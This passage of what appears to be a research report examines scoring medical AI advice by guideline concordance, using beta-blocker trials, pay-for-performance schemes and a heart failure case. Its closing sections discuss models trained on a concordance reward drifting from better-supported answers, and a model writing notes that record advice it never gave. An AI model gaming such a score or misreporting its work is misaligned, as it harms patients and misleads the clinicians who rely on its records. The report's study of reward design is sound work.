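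|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 4.2% | 5.7% | 15 fewer |
| Stroke | 1.0% | 0.5% | 5 more |
| Death from any cause | 3.1% | 2.3% | 8 more |

Metoprolol improved the main outcome in POISE, which combined deaths from heart and blood vessel disease with nonfatal heart attacks and cardiac arrests. The harm appeared only in the separate counts of strokes and total deaths. Both rose, probably in part because the drug lowered some patients' blood pressure too far.

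In 2009, after POISE, a European Society of Cardiology panel still strongly recommended beta-blockers for patients with known coronary disease and for those facing high-risk operations. The panel had a reasonable argument for discounting POISE, because doctors in that trial had given a high dose just before surgery, while the DECREASE researchers had started with a low dose, usually weeks ahead, and adjusted it.

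That argument relied on the DECREASE results. In 2011, Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam dismissed the trials' lead researcher, who had also chaired the European panel, for scientific misconduct. He expressed regret but said his errors were unintentional. Investigators later found serious problems in several of the trials, but they did not examine the 1999 trial.

In 2014, Bouri and colleagues pooled the nine remaining trials and found that starting a beta-blocker before surgery raised deaths within 30 days by 27 percent. About four-fifths of the patients came from POISE, so the analysis adds little independent confirmation. It mainly shows how much the case for the practice had depended on DECREASE.

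US guidelines from 2014 and 2024 advise against starting a beta-blocker on the day of surgery, and the European guideline from 2022 advises against starting one routinely. All three still recommend that patients already taking a beta-blocker continue it. The reversal applies to new prescriptions, so a model that told every surgical patient to avoid beta-blockers would be giving dangerous advice.

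### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

The evidence for giving beta-blockers to heart attack survivors was much stronger. In one large trial from the early 1980s, 7.2 percent of patients on propranolol died, compared with 9.8 percent on placebo (Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues, 2026, *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction*). A later analysis of many trials found that long-term treatment reduced deaths by 23 percent.

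Those results may have been right for patients at the time. Since then, doctors have begun reopening blocked arteries within hours and prescribing statins and better drugs against clots. More sensitive blood tests also detect small heart attacks that doctors would once have missed. The average survivor now has less heart damage and a lower risk of dying, so there is less harm for a beta-blocker to prevent.

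How much damage remains is usually measured by the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Doctors call it preserved at 50 percent or above, mildly reduced from 40 to 49 percent, and reduced below 40 percent. Beta-blockers clearly help patients in the lowest group. Three recent trials tested them in the others, leaving out anyone who needed a beta-blocker for another reason:

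| Trial | Patients | Ejection fraction | Main outcome | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI (2024) | 5,020 | At least 50% | Death or another heart attack | 0.96 (0.79–1.16) |
| REBOOT (2025) | 8,438 | Above 40% | Death, another heart attack or hospital stay for heart failure | 1.04 (0.89–1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK (2025) | 5,574 | At least 40% | Death, another heart attack, unplanned artery procedure, stroke, heart failure or dangerous heart rhythm | 0.85 (0.75–0.98) |

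The hazard ratio compares how quickly events occurred with and without a beta-blocker. A value below 1 favours the drug, and an interval that includes 1 means the result is consistent with no effect.

In the REDUCE-AMI trial, which ran mostly in Sweden, 7.9 percent of patients assigned to beta-blockers and 8.3 percent of those assigned to no beta-blocker died or had another heart attack over about three and a half years (American College of Cardiology, *Randomized Evaluation of Decreased Usage of Beta-Blockers After Acute Myocardial Infarction*, 2024). *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction without Reduced Ejection Fraction* (Ibanez, Latini and Rossello, 2025) also reports no benefit from beta-blockers in the REBOOT trial in Spain and Italy.

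The BETAMI-DANBLOCK trial, in Norway and Denmark, had a different result. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction in Patients without Heart Failure* (Munkhaugen, Kristensen and Halvorsen, 2025) reports that 14.2 percent of patients on a beta-blocker had one of the listed events, compared with 16.3 percent of those not on one. Most of the difference came from new heart attacks (5.0 against 6.7 percent). Death rates were almost equal, at 4.2 and 4.4 percent.

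*Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* proposes that the results differed because BETAMI-DANBLOCK had more patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction. This can explain only a little of the difference, since these patients made up about 15 percent of BETAMI-DANBLOCK and 12 percent of REBOOT. The same review notes that fewer patients in BETAMI-DANBLOCK received the other modern drugs, which left more risk for a beta-blocker to reduce. Chance may also have contributed, because the two confidence intervals overlap.

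*Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 17,801 patients with a preserved ejection fraction from these trials and a smaller Japanese one. Death, another heart attack or heart failure occurred in 8.1 percent of those on a beta-blocker and 8.3 percent of the rest. A similar analysis of 1,885 patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction found a benefit. *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* reports 3.3 such events per 100 patients a year with a beta-blocker and 4.3 without.

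The drug therefore seems to help below an ejection fraction of 50 percent and to do little above it, though 50 percent is not a sharp biological boundary. Some benefit above it is still possible. In the larger analysis, 360 patients in the beta-blocker group and 407 in the other group had another heart attack, a difference that could be due to chance. Many patients also didn't stick to their assigned treatment, which would hide part of any real effect. After a year in REDUCE-AMI, 18 percent of the beta-blocker group were not taking the drug and 14 percent of the other group were.

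The result also applies to fewer patients than the headlines suggested. *Secondary prevention with beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* (2026), by the BETAMI-DANBLOCK team, explains that the trial excluded about 70 percent of the heart attack patients screened, mainly because they had another reason to take a beta-blocker. The team accepts that patients with normal heart function and no other reason to take the drug do not benefit, even though its own trial was the one that favoured beta-blockers.

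Stopping the drug is a separate question, because patients who have taken it for years may react badly to withdrawal. In ABYSS, a French trial of 3,698 patients, those who stopped had 16 percent more events, mostly hospital stays, with no difference in deaths or heart attacks. Patients and doctors knew who had stopped, and Cosentino and colleagues suggest that this may have affected decisions about hospital admission. In a later trial, SMART-DECISION, stopping after at least a year was no worse than continuing.

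### How far the heart attack guidelines have moved

By late September 2026, no guideline on heart attacks had taken in the two trials from 2025, according to Cosentino and colleagues. The current advice for a stable patient with a preserved ejection fraction varies:

| Guideline | Advice |
|---|---|
| European Society of Cardiology, 2023 | Moderate recommendation for a beta-blocker (Class IIa, Level B) |
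| ACC/AHA, 2025 | Strong recommendation to start one within 24 hours, whatever the ejection fraction (Class 1, Level A) |
| Australia, 2025 | Consider withholding it after a procedure to restore blood flow, if the patient takes the other recommended drugs |
| NICE, England | Offer one as soon as possible and consider continuing it for 12 months |

The Australian panel had read the same evidence as the American one. Brieger, Cullen and colleagues (2026) summarize its *Australian Clinical Guideline for Diagnosing and Managing Acute Coronary Syndromes 2025*, which replaced a 2016 version, and Chapman (2025) quotes the new wording in *Conflicting data support selective approach to beta-blocker use post-MI*. According to The Medical Republic's *Freshly hatched acute coronary syndrome guideline*, the panel's reason was that beta-blockers do not reduce deaths or heart attacks in these patients.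 According to the summary in Primary Care Notebook's *NICE guidance*, NICE's advice is a compromise between the Australian and American positions.

The US panel discussed REDUCE-AMI but kept its recommendation. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, argues that it should now change. He was one of the REDUCE-AMI researchers, so he has a stake in the answer, but the pooled data support him on patients with preserved function. US advice on long-term use had already shifted. As Howard (2026) reports in *After a heart attack, beta-blockers are often a lifelong medicine*, a 2023 guideline on chronic coronary disease stopped recommending long-term beta-blockers for patients with no heart attack in the past year. (Patients with a low ejection fraction or another reason to take one are an exception.)

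By contrast, advice has moved toward beta-blockers for patients with mildly reduced heart function. The 2026 European heart failure guideline strongly recommends them for patients with an ejection fraction below 50 percent who have heart failure or early signs of it.

### How a concordance score treats early dissent

Suppose a model advises against starting a beta-blocker for a stable patient who has an ejection fraction of 60 percent and no other reason to take one. The pooled trials support this advice, but a grader who uses the 2025 ACC/AHA guideline gives it 0. A reward based on that score would train the model away from the better-supported answer, as it would have with aspirin in the early 1980s.

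Giving more weight to well-supported recommendations would make this error worse. The US recommendation carries Level A, the top grade of evidence, so a reward weighted by certainty would give the largest possible penalty to the model that disagreed with it. A panel can grade old trials accurately and still make a recommendation that is wrong for today's patients. Weighting would have worked better for the drugs in CAST, which were supported only by evidence on a surrogate outcome.

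The score isn't always unfair to a model that disagrees with a guideline, though. A model that rejected beta-blockers for these patients in 2015 would have had no good trial to cite, and might have been right only by luck. It might also have rejected them for patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction, who seem to benefit.

### When dissent from guidelines helps

Whether patients would benefit if models contradicted guidelines more often depends on how often the models are right when they disagree.

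In a hypothetical guideline, 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong. Model A disagrees with 14 of the 100: 5 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 90 sound ones. Someone who follows Model A gets 86 right answers, 81 from the other sound recommendations and 5 from the errors it corrects. Someone who always follows the guideline gets 90, so Model A gives worse advice overall even though it corrects half of the guideline's errors.

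Two more models show how little the concordance score reveals about this:

| Source of advice | Correct dissents | Mistaken dissents | Concordance score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Model A | 5 | 9 | 86 | 86 |
| Model B | 9 | 5 | 86 | 94 |
| Model C | 3 | 1 | 96 | 92 |

A model gains a right answer when it correctly departs from the guideline and loses one when it departs by mistake, so departing helps only if it is right more than half the time. Models A and B have the same concordance score, but Model B gives eight more right answers. Rewarding concordance would push both models towards the guideline, which would improve Model A and make Model B worse.

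Model A does harm even though it does better than chance at picking recommendations to reject. It is right in 5 of 14 cases, or 36 percent, whereas a model that picked at random would be right 10 percent of the time.

The result also depends on how many recommendations are wrong. Model A rejects half of the wrong recommendations and a tenth of the sound ones. If 40 recommendations in 100 were wrong, it would correctly reject 20 and mistakenly reject 6. Following it would then produce 74 right answers, compared with 60 for following the guideline. Someone who misreads the 2013 review as giving an error rate for all of medicine would therefore trust a model far too much when it disagrees with a guideline.

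This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they rarely are. If withholding a drug that works does nine times as much harm as giving one that doesn't, a model that advises against the drug has to be right more than 90 percent of the time to do more good than harm. Beta-blockers after a heart attack are closer to that case. In the 1980s they prevented two or three deaths per 100 patients, while a patient who takes one needlessly today mostly faces mild side effects and a cost that Howard puts at around $20 a month or less. For a drug as dangerous as those in CAST, the required accuracy could fall below 50 percent.

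Researchers could measure how often a model is right when it disagrees with standard practice by recording its advice before trial results are known. They would have to include trials that confirm standard practice as well as trials that overturn it, since a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score on reversals alone. Even with both included, a model that rejected every practice would have been right 51 percent of the time on the articles with clear findings in the 2013 review, of which 146 reversed an established practice and 138 reaffirmed one. The same model could do disastrous harm by rejecting the thousands of recommendations that nobody has thought worth testing.

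## Studies of clinicians who followed guidelines or were paid to

Doctors also depart from guidelines, in more than 40% of cases by the best-known counts, so researchers can compare patients whose care matched a guideline with patients whose care didn't. Health systems have also paid clinicians to follow guidelines, which is the closest human equivalent of rewarding an AI for agreeing with them during training.

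### How often clinicians follow guidelines

*The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2003) is the usual source for how much recommended care American patients receive. The researchers phoned adults in 12 metropolitan areas and obtained medical records for 6,712 of them. Nurses checked the records against 439 indicators. Staff physicians had drawn these indicators from national guidelines and medical research, and expert panels had rated them as valid. Patients received 54.9 percent of the recommended care, ranging from 78.7 percent for cataracts to 10.5 percent for alcohol dependence.

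In *CareTrack*, Runciman, Hunt and colleagues (2012) used similar methods in Australia and found that patients received appropriate care at 57 percent of 35,573 encounters. Among the providers with the most encounters, the rate ranged from 32 to 86 percent.

These rates depend heavily on the indicators. Ackermann (2012), in *Barriers to “appropriate care” in general practice*, notes that 380 of the 522 Australian indicators (73 percent) rested on consensus or expert opinion. Clinicians used four recommended risk-scoring tools in only 1 percent of eligible encounters, but a doctor who judged the risk correctly without the tool would also have been counted as failing. *Disparities in receipt of recommended care among younger versus older medicare beneficiaries* used a different set of indicators and found that Medicare patients received 72.1 percent of recommended care between 2001 and 2008.

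Participation was also low. The American study covered 37 percent of eligible adults, and the Australian one included 1,154 people from the 15,292 households it contacted. The figure of 55 to 60 percent is therefore a rough estimate, and it doesn't show how many of the departures were mistakes.

### Doctors as patients

If doctors and patients depart from guidelines mainly out of ignorance, patients with a doctor in the family should follow them more closely. In *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022) used Swedish records to test this for 63 prescription drug guidelines. Of the 5.9 million people they studied, about 149,000 were doctors or had a partner, parent or child who was one.

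Patients without a doctor in the close family followed the guidelines 54.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent for similar patients with one. For patients who were doctors themselves, the gap was 8.4 percentage points.

Finkelstein and colleagues think that access to medical knowledge makes some patients confident enough to ignore guidelines they don't believe serve them. The gap was largest for antibiotics, at 5.2 points. Antibiotic guidelines recommend starting with a narrower drug, partly because this slows the spread of resistant bacteria, a benefit that goes mostly to people other than the patient. In pregnancy, the gap was smaller for drugs that women should avoid altogether than for drugs they may take when clearly necessary. But there was still a gap for well-supported guidelines.

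The data in this study record which drugs patients bought but not who prescribed them. They therefore don't show that doctors take a more personal approach when they treat their own relatives, though Kaul and Khurshid cite the study as a sign that they may. The data also don't show that doctors' families were better off, and the researchers say that informed patients may simply be overconfident.

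The antibiotic result matters for scoring AI advice because some guidelines recommend a treatment that is slightly worse for the patient to protect public health. Even if such a guideline were perfect, agreement with it would not measure only the benefit to that patient.

### Concordant care and survival

Several studies have found that patients who receive recommended care live longer. *Associations between outpatient heart failure process-of-care measures and mortality* (2011), by Fonarow, Albert and colleagues, followed patients with weakened hearts at 167 American cardiology practices. Within two years, 22.1 percent had died. Each 10 percent improvement in a combined score for recommended care was associated with 13 percent lower odds of death.

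Results in cancer are mixed. In *Adherence to Treatment Guidelines and Associated Survival in Older Patients*, older men with prostate cancer survived for less time when their treatment departed from guidelines, even after the researchers adjusted for health and tumour type. But *Guideline- Versus Non-Guideline-Based Neoadjuvant Management of Clinical T4 Rectal Cancer* did not find shorter survival among patients treated outside the guideline. Their three-year survival, counting only deaths from the cancer, was 96.3 percent, compared with 91.1 percent for patients whose treatment followed the guideline, a difference that chance could easily explain.

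The link is weaker when researchers compare whole hospitals. Werner and Bradlow (2006), in *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates*, studied 3,657 American hospitals using ten process measures, which record what staff do, such as giving aspirin on arrival. They compared hospitals at the 75th percentile on these measures with hospitals at the 25th. For heart attacks, the higher-scoring hospitals had 0.6 fewer deaths per 100 patients within 30 days and 1.2 fewer within a year. For heart failure, the difference after a year was only 0.2. Bradley, Herrin and colleagues (2006), in *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction*, found that heart attack measures together explained 6 percent of the variation between hospitals in 30-day death rates.

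Harvard researchers reported a result that sounds much better but is compatible with the previous finding. According to the Commonwealth Fund's *The Inverse Relationship Between Mortality Rates and Performance* (2007), high scores on these measures were associated with 7 to 15 percent lower odds of death. If 12 in 100 patients would otherwise die, that means about one or two fewer deaths per 100.

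The choice of measures also affects the result. An earlier study led by Fonarow (2007) tested the official heart failure measures on 5,791 patients from 91 hospitals. *Payers for Performance Beware*, by Phillips, reports that most of the measures did not predict death or readmission in the 60 to 90 days after discharge. The exception was prescribing ACE inhibitors or similar drugs, which have strong trial evidence behind them. The measures that predicted neither outcome included giving patients written discharge instructions, which a nurse can do without the patient learning anything.

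Even where hospitals with higher scores have better survival, the measured care may not be the cause. In *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care*, Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008) used clinical trial results to estimate how many deaths the measured treatments should prevent. For most heart attack measures, the actual difference in deaths between high- and low-scoring hospitals was about three times as large. Hospitals that reliably give aspirin presumably also do other things well, such as noticing quickly when a patient gets worse. A hospital that improved only its aspirin score would not improve in these other ways.

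### Why healthier patients get more recommended care

Doctors often withhold demanding treatments from patients who seem too frail for them. Frail patients are also more likely to die whatever the doctor does. Because frailty affects both the treatment and the outcome, it can make a useless treatment look very effective, a problem called confounding.

In this invented example, a guideline recommends a drug that has no effect for all 200 patients. With or without the drug, 10% of robust patients and 40% of frail patients die within a year.

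| | Received the drug | Died | Did not receive it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust patients | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Frail patients | 30 | 12 | 70 | 28 |
| Total | 110 | 20 (18%) | 90 | 30 (33%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that following the guideline nearly halves the death rate. Comparing robust patients with robust patients, and frail with frail, removes the error, but only if someone recorded who was frail. Werner and Bradlow's hospital comparison used administrative data. VA HSR&D, the health research service of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, points out that these data may leave out some of a patient's other illnesses. In *Association of Treatment Intensity With Survival in Older Patients With Hodgkin Lymphoma*, the apparent benefit of more intensive treatment shrank once the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure.

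Timing can also make a treatment look more effective than it is. If a patient dies two weeks after diagnosis, before chemotherapy could begin, a simple analysis counts that death against the untreated group. *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups* explains that this makes the treated group appear to do better even if the treatment does nothing. The bias is severe for long courses of treatment. *Completion of ≥6 cycles of adjuvant temozolomide*, a study of brain tumours, notes that a patient must survive about six months to complete six cycles of the drug. Researchers can reduce the bias by starting the comparison later and including only patients still alive at that point.

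Patients who follow instructions also differ from those who don't. In the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of heart drugs, 15 percent of the men who reliably took their placebo died within five years, compared with 28 percent of those who often skipped it. The pills contained no drug, so something else about the reliable men must explain the difference.

Confounding can also hide a real benefit. In the 2011 heart failure study, patients on aldosterone antagonists did not live longer than other eligible patients, although randomized trials had shown that these drugs save lives. Doctors may have reserved these drugs for the sickest patients.

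### Were the departures well chosen?

Doctors who ignore a guideline may know something about the patient that the guideline panel could not. VoxEU's *Improving patient care using clinical guidelines and judgement* says that no welfare analysis supports many commentators' assumption that adherence is better than clinicians' own decisions. One research team has tested this assumption for a common medical decision, and its answer changed.

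Warfarin prevents strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation but can cause dangerous bleeding, so doctors have to decide which patients to treat. From 2006, US guidelines based this decision on a score called CHADS2, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke.

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied about 113,000 newly diagnosed patients in the US veterans' health system. They searched doctors' notes for each doctor's first mention of CHADS2. Doctors changed their prescribing only a little after that, and still departed from the guideline in more than 40 percent of cases. Lack of awareness therefore explained little of their failure to follow it.

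To judge the departures, the team applied machine learning to data from eight randomized trials and estimated how much warfarin would reduce each patient's risk of stroke. In the paper's 2021 revision, they concluded that doctors chose whom to treat about as well as random selection would. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest CHADS2 scores would prevent 18 percent more strokes for each bleed caused. Finkelstein and colleagues cited this work as evidence that doctors' departures from guidelines harm patients.

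The team has since revised its conclusion. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025), in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, report that strictly following the CHADS2 guideline might do worse than treating patients at random. The trials showed whose strokes warfarin prevents, but not whose bleeding it makes worse. The patients with the most to gain were also more likely to bleed even without the drug. Two invented patients show why this matters:

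| Per 100 patients of each type | Type X | Type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes that warfarin prevents | 8 | 3 |
| Serious bleeds without warfarin | 8 | 2 |
| Extra bleeds if warfarin adds the same risk for everyone | 3 | 3 |
| Extra bleeds if warfarin doubles each patient's own risk | 8 | 2 |

If warfarin adds the same bleeding risk for everyone, it prevents 2.7 strokes per bleed in Type X and 1.0 in Type Y, so doctors should treat Type X first, as CHADS2 suggests. If warfarin doubles each patient's bleeding risk, it prevents 1.0 stroke per bleed in Type X and 1.5 in Type Y, so doctors should treat Type Y first.

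Abaluck and colleagues simulated doctors' decisions under both assumptions. No doctor did better than CHADS2 if the added risk was equal for all patients, but more than 90 percent did if it was proportional. The trials cannot establish which assumption is right, partly because their patients were healthier than the veterans. Without treatment, 2.7 percent of trial patients had a serious bleed, compared with an estimated 5.0 percent of the veterans. In an abstract for *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, Chan, another member of the team, adds that ranking patients by how likely doctors in general were to treat them also did better than strict adherence.

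CHADS2 also doesn't account for the many people with atrial fibrillation who die of something else before a stroke could happen. Shah, van Walraven and colleagues note that guidelines' estimates of the benefit of treatment don't account for these deaths either.

The doctors in this study may therefore have been careless, or they may have been protecting patients from a harm the guideline left out. They would get a lower concordance score in either case.

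### Paying British family doctors

In 2004, the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which paid family doctors' practices for their performance on 146 indicators. One was the share of patients with high blood pressure whose latest reading was 150/90 or lower. The payments could make up about a quarter of a practice's income. Doctors could exclude patients for whom a target was unsuitable.

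Doran and colleagues (2006) found that the median English practice met the clinical targets for 83 percent of eligible patients in the first year. But care had already been improving before 2004. Campbell and colleagues (2009) tracked 42 practices and found that improvement sped up for asthma and diabetes but not for heart disease, and had slowed for all three by 2007. Aspects of asthma and heart disease care that earned no payment got worse. Patients also became less likely to see their usual doctor.

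The scheme's effect on health was small at best. Ryan and colleagues (2016) compared Britain with similar countries and estimated that the scheme prevented 3.7 deaths a year from the targeted conditions per 100,000 people, with a plausible range from 8.2 fewer deaths to 0.8 more. Serumaga and colleagues (2011) found no effect on blood pressure, strokes or heart attacks among 470,000 patients with high blood pressure. However, Harrison and colleagues (2014) found that by 2010–11, emergency admissions for conditions covered by the payments were 8 percent lower than expected from the trend in similar conditions without payments.

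Some of the high scores came from better recording. In 2014, the scheme stopped paying for some indicators, and Minchin and colleagues (2018) studied the effect in about 2,800 English practices. Within a year, the share of patients with high blood pressure whose records showed lifestyle advice had fallen by 62 percentage points. Thyroid tests, which laboratories report automatically, fell by only 12 points. The drop in advice actually given was probably smaller than the records suggest. Many doctors had likely stopped ticking the box, or had been ticking it after a very brief conversation.

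Carey and colleagues (2009) found another sign of this in blood pressure records, where readings just below the 150 target became more common relative to readings just above it. A doctor can produce that pattern honestly, by measuring again when the first reading is slightly high, or by rounding down, but neither practice changes the patient's risk of stroke much.

However, the payments affected care as well as record-keeping. Scotland abolished its version of the scheme in 2016, and Morales and colleagues (2023) compared it with England, which kept paying. Three years later, Scotland's performance had fallen behind England's on 10 of 16 indicators, including foot checks for people with diabetes.

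### Bonuses for American hospitals

From 2003 to 2009, Medicare ran a trial scheme with Premier, an alliance of hospitals. About 250 hospitals competed on about 30 measures, most of which tracked whether patients received recommended care for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, heart bypass surgery, and hip and knee replacements. For each condition, the top tenth of hospitals received a 2 percent bonus on their Medicare payments for that condition, and the next tenth received 1 percent.

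Lindenauer and colleagues (2007) found that, over two years, the hospitals' scores rose by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points more than those of hospitals that only had to publish their results. Jha and colleagues (2012) then compared deaths within 30 days over six years:

| | Premier hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate at the start | 12.33% | 12.40% |
| Death rate after six years | 11.82% | 11.74% |

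The bonus scheme was a poor test of whether following guidelines saves lives. Suppose the bonuses led 4 more patients in every 100 to receive a treatment that cuts a 12 percent risk of death by a fifth. That would prevent about one death per 1,000 patients. Jha and colleagues could not have detected an effect that small, because the statistical uncertainty in their final comparison was about four times as large. Their result rules out a large benefit from the bonuses, but the treatments may still save lives.

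Hospitals in north-west England copied the scheme in 2008. Sutton and colleagues (2012) found that the death rate from three of the conditions fell by 1.3 percentage points more there than in the rest of England during the first 18 months. The small rise in process scores could not explain a difference nearly that large, so the hospitals may have improved in ways that nobody measured. They had also met regularly to share what they learned. Two years later, Kristensen and colleagues (2014) found that the rest of England had caught up.

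### Antibiotics within four hours

American hospitals also had to report how many pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arriving. Medicare tied part of their annual payment increase to reporting this and other measures, and the Premier scheme paid bonuses for good scores.

The rule came from observational research. Houck and colleagues (2004) studied almost 14,000 older patients and found that 11.6 percent of those treated within four hours died within 30 days, compared with 12.7 percent of those treated later. But pneumonia is harder to recognize in patients who are confused or have no fever, and these patients are often sicker. Waterer and colleagues (2006) found that such patients waited longer for treatment. When the researchers accounted for these differences, the link between delay and death was no longer significant.

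Doctors could meet the deadline by treating patients before they were sure of the diagnosis. Kanwar and colleagues (2007) compared patients admitted to one hospital for pneumonia before and after the rule. The share who received antibiotics within four hours rose from 54 to 66 percent, but the share who turned out to have pneumonia fell from 76 to 59 percent. The others had received antibiotics they may not have needed, which can cause side effects and resistant infections, and doctors may have missed the real cause of their symptoms.

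The measure could not detect this harm because it counted only patients whose final diagnosis was pneumonia, so it missed patients with heart failure who received needless antibiotics. But the problem may not have been widespread. Friedberg and colleagues (2009) examined a national sample of 13,000 emergency visits for breathing problems and found no rise in pneumonia diagnoses or antibiotic use after reporting began. Medicare later extended the limit to six hours and eventually dropped the measure.

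### Blood-sugar targets in diabetes

The British scheme also paid for keeping patients' HbA1c below a target. HbA1c is a surrogate endpoint that measures average blood sugar over about three months. A large British trial had found that lower levels reduced damage to the eyes and kidneys in newly diagnosed patients, so lowering them further seemed reasonable.

In 2008, an American and Canadian trial called ACCORD tested this in 10,251 people who had lived with type 2 diabetes for years and were at high risk of heart disease. Half aimed for an HbA1c below 6 percent and the rest for 7 to 7.9 percent. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment early because 257 patients in the lower-target group had died, compared with 203 in the other. Episodes of low blood sugar that needed medical help were also three times as common in the lower-target group.

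A year later, the British scheme lowered its strictest target from 7.5 to 7 percent. Lehman and Krumholz (2009) objected that this would encourage doctors to overtreat patients, and in 2011 the scheme returned to 7.5 percent. The ACCORD trial had tested a goal below 7 percent, so it did not prove that 7 percent was harmful, but it gave good reason not to pay doctors for lower numbers in every patient. In the United States, the organization that grades health plans had introduced its own 7 percent measure, which it limited after the trial to younger patients without heart disease or other serious complications.

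The British payments may have done little to lower blood sugar. Calvert and colleagues (2009) studied 147 practices and found that blood sugar control was already improving before 2004 and improved more slowly afterwards. It is also hard to say how many patients the targets harmed. Lipska and colleagues (2014) found that among older Americans on Medicare, hospital admissions for low blood sugar rose by 12 percent between 1999 and 2011, while admissions for high blood sugar fell by 39 percent. Targets may have contributed to both changes, but so may new drugs and better monitoring.

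Mendelson and colleagues (2017) reviewed 69 studies of payment schemes. They found weak evidence that, over two or three years, payments improve the care doctors are paid for, and no clear evidence that patients become healthier.

### What carries over to training a model

The hospital studies suggest that a score can become a worse measure of quality once someone optimizes for it. Hospitals with high scores had fewer deaths partly because they were generally good hospitals. Similarly, a model that scores well on guideline agreement without being trained for it may do so because it reasons well about medicine. Another model trained to reach the same score may not reason as well.

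The pneumonia rule shows why it matters which cases are included in training. If every training case that rewards antibiotics involves a patient who has pneumonia, the model never loses points for recommending them too readily. A developer can avoid this by adding patients with similar symptoms but a different illness. In Britain, care that the payments didn't cover declined, and a model's advice could similarly get worse in ways the rubric doesn't score.

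Other lessons apply less well to models, because doctors have motives besides the payment. Most of a British doctor's income did not depend on the targets. A doctor who pushes an elderly patient's blood sugar too low may see her again after a fall, and can then relax the target and exclude her from the count. During training, a model has only the reward and what it learned earlier to guide it. It gets no follow-up visit with the patient, and it can make exceptions only if the reward allows them. A mistaken target is therefore likely to affect a model more than it affected doctors.

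Training can also change behaviour far more than bonuses did. The Premier hospitals' scores rose by about 4 points more than other hospitals' scores, while GUIDER raised a model's adherence from 47 to 74 percent. We therefore can't infer much from the weak results of payment schemes about how such a large change would affect patients. It could greatly increase both the benefit of following a correct guideline and the harm of following a wrong one. The effects of payments also tended to fade after the payments ended, whereas a trained model's behaviour lasts until someone retrains it.

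Models are in some respects easier to manage than doctors. A developer can change a bad reward and retrain within weeks, without negotiating a new contract with thousands of doctors. A model that only gives advice also can't round down a blood pressure reading, although one that writes the patient's notes could record advice it never gave. But a developer who trains a model on invented cases can't count deaths and hospital admissions among real patients, as the people who ran the payment schemes could.

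## Individual cases and patient outcomes as a check on guideline scores

Researchers can check guideline scores against what happens to patients by studying individual cases or by running trials of AI advice. In one published case, following an AI answer that relied on heart failure guidelines would have increased the dose of a drug that the patient's physician reduced. In a randomized trial in Kenya, reviewers thought an AI tool improved clinicians' treatment plans, but the tool did not measurably reduce the number of patients whose treatment failed.

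### Swollen legs and a diuretic

*Optimizing Medications in Patients with Cardiovascular Disease* (Ha, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) describes an 87-year-old woman with heart failure who had taken diltiazem for a long time. Diltiazem slows the heart and lowers blood pressure, but it can make fluid collect in the legs. When her swelling got worse, she was given furosemide, a diuretic that makes the kidneys remove water. Furosemide also removes potassium, so she needed potassium supplements. This is a prescribing cascade, in which clinicians mistake a drug's side effect for a new medical problem and prescribe another drug to treat it.

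Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a question for AI systems. They listed the woman's five drugs and said that her legs were swollen, she walked unsteadily and she often missed doses. A recent scan had also shown that her ejection fraction had fallen below 40 percent. They then asked for the next steps of treatment. OpenEvidence, the search tool for clinicians, called its answer "guideline-directed":

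| Drug | OpenEvidence | Her physician |
|---|---|---|
| Diltiazem | No advice to stop it | Stop it and use losartan instead |
| Furosemide | Raise the dose, for example from 40 to 80 mg a day | Lower the dose |
| Metoprolol (a beta-blocker) | Continue a beta-blocker such as the long-acting form | Switch to the long-acting form, taken once a day instead of twice |
| Other new drugs | An SGLT2 inhibitor, spironolactone and possibly sacubitril-valsartan | None |

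Ha and colleagues report that the woman's symptoms improved notably after her care team resolved the cascade. OpenEvidence's plan would have left her on seven or eight drugs instead of five, when she was already missing doses. A higher dose of furosemide could also have lowered her potassium further.

Guidelines also advise against diltiazem for this patient, so the case does not simply show that the guideline was wrong and the physician was right. The US heart failure recommendations in the American Heart Association's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* put drugs of its type in Class 3: Harm, with Level A evidence, for patients with a reduced ejection fraction. OpenEvidence therefore missed a strong, well-supported recommendation as well as the cascade.

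A guideline score could still have ranked its answer above the physician's. The invented rubric below gives one point for each main step that guidelines recommend for this kind of heart failure. The comparison also includes ChatGPT for Clinicians, which Kaul and Khurshid asked the same question.

| Criterion | OpenEvidence | ChatGPT for Clinicians | Her physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop diltiazem | 0 | 1 | 1 |
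| Give losartan or a related drug | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give a beta-blocker proven in heart failure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give spironolactone or a similar drug | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Give an SGLT2 inhibitor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 3 |

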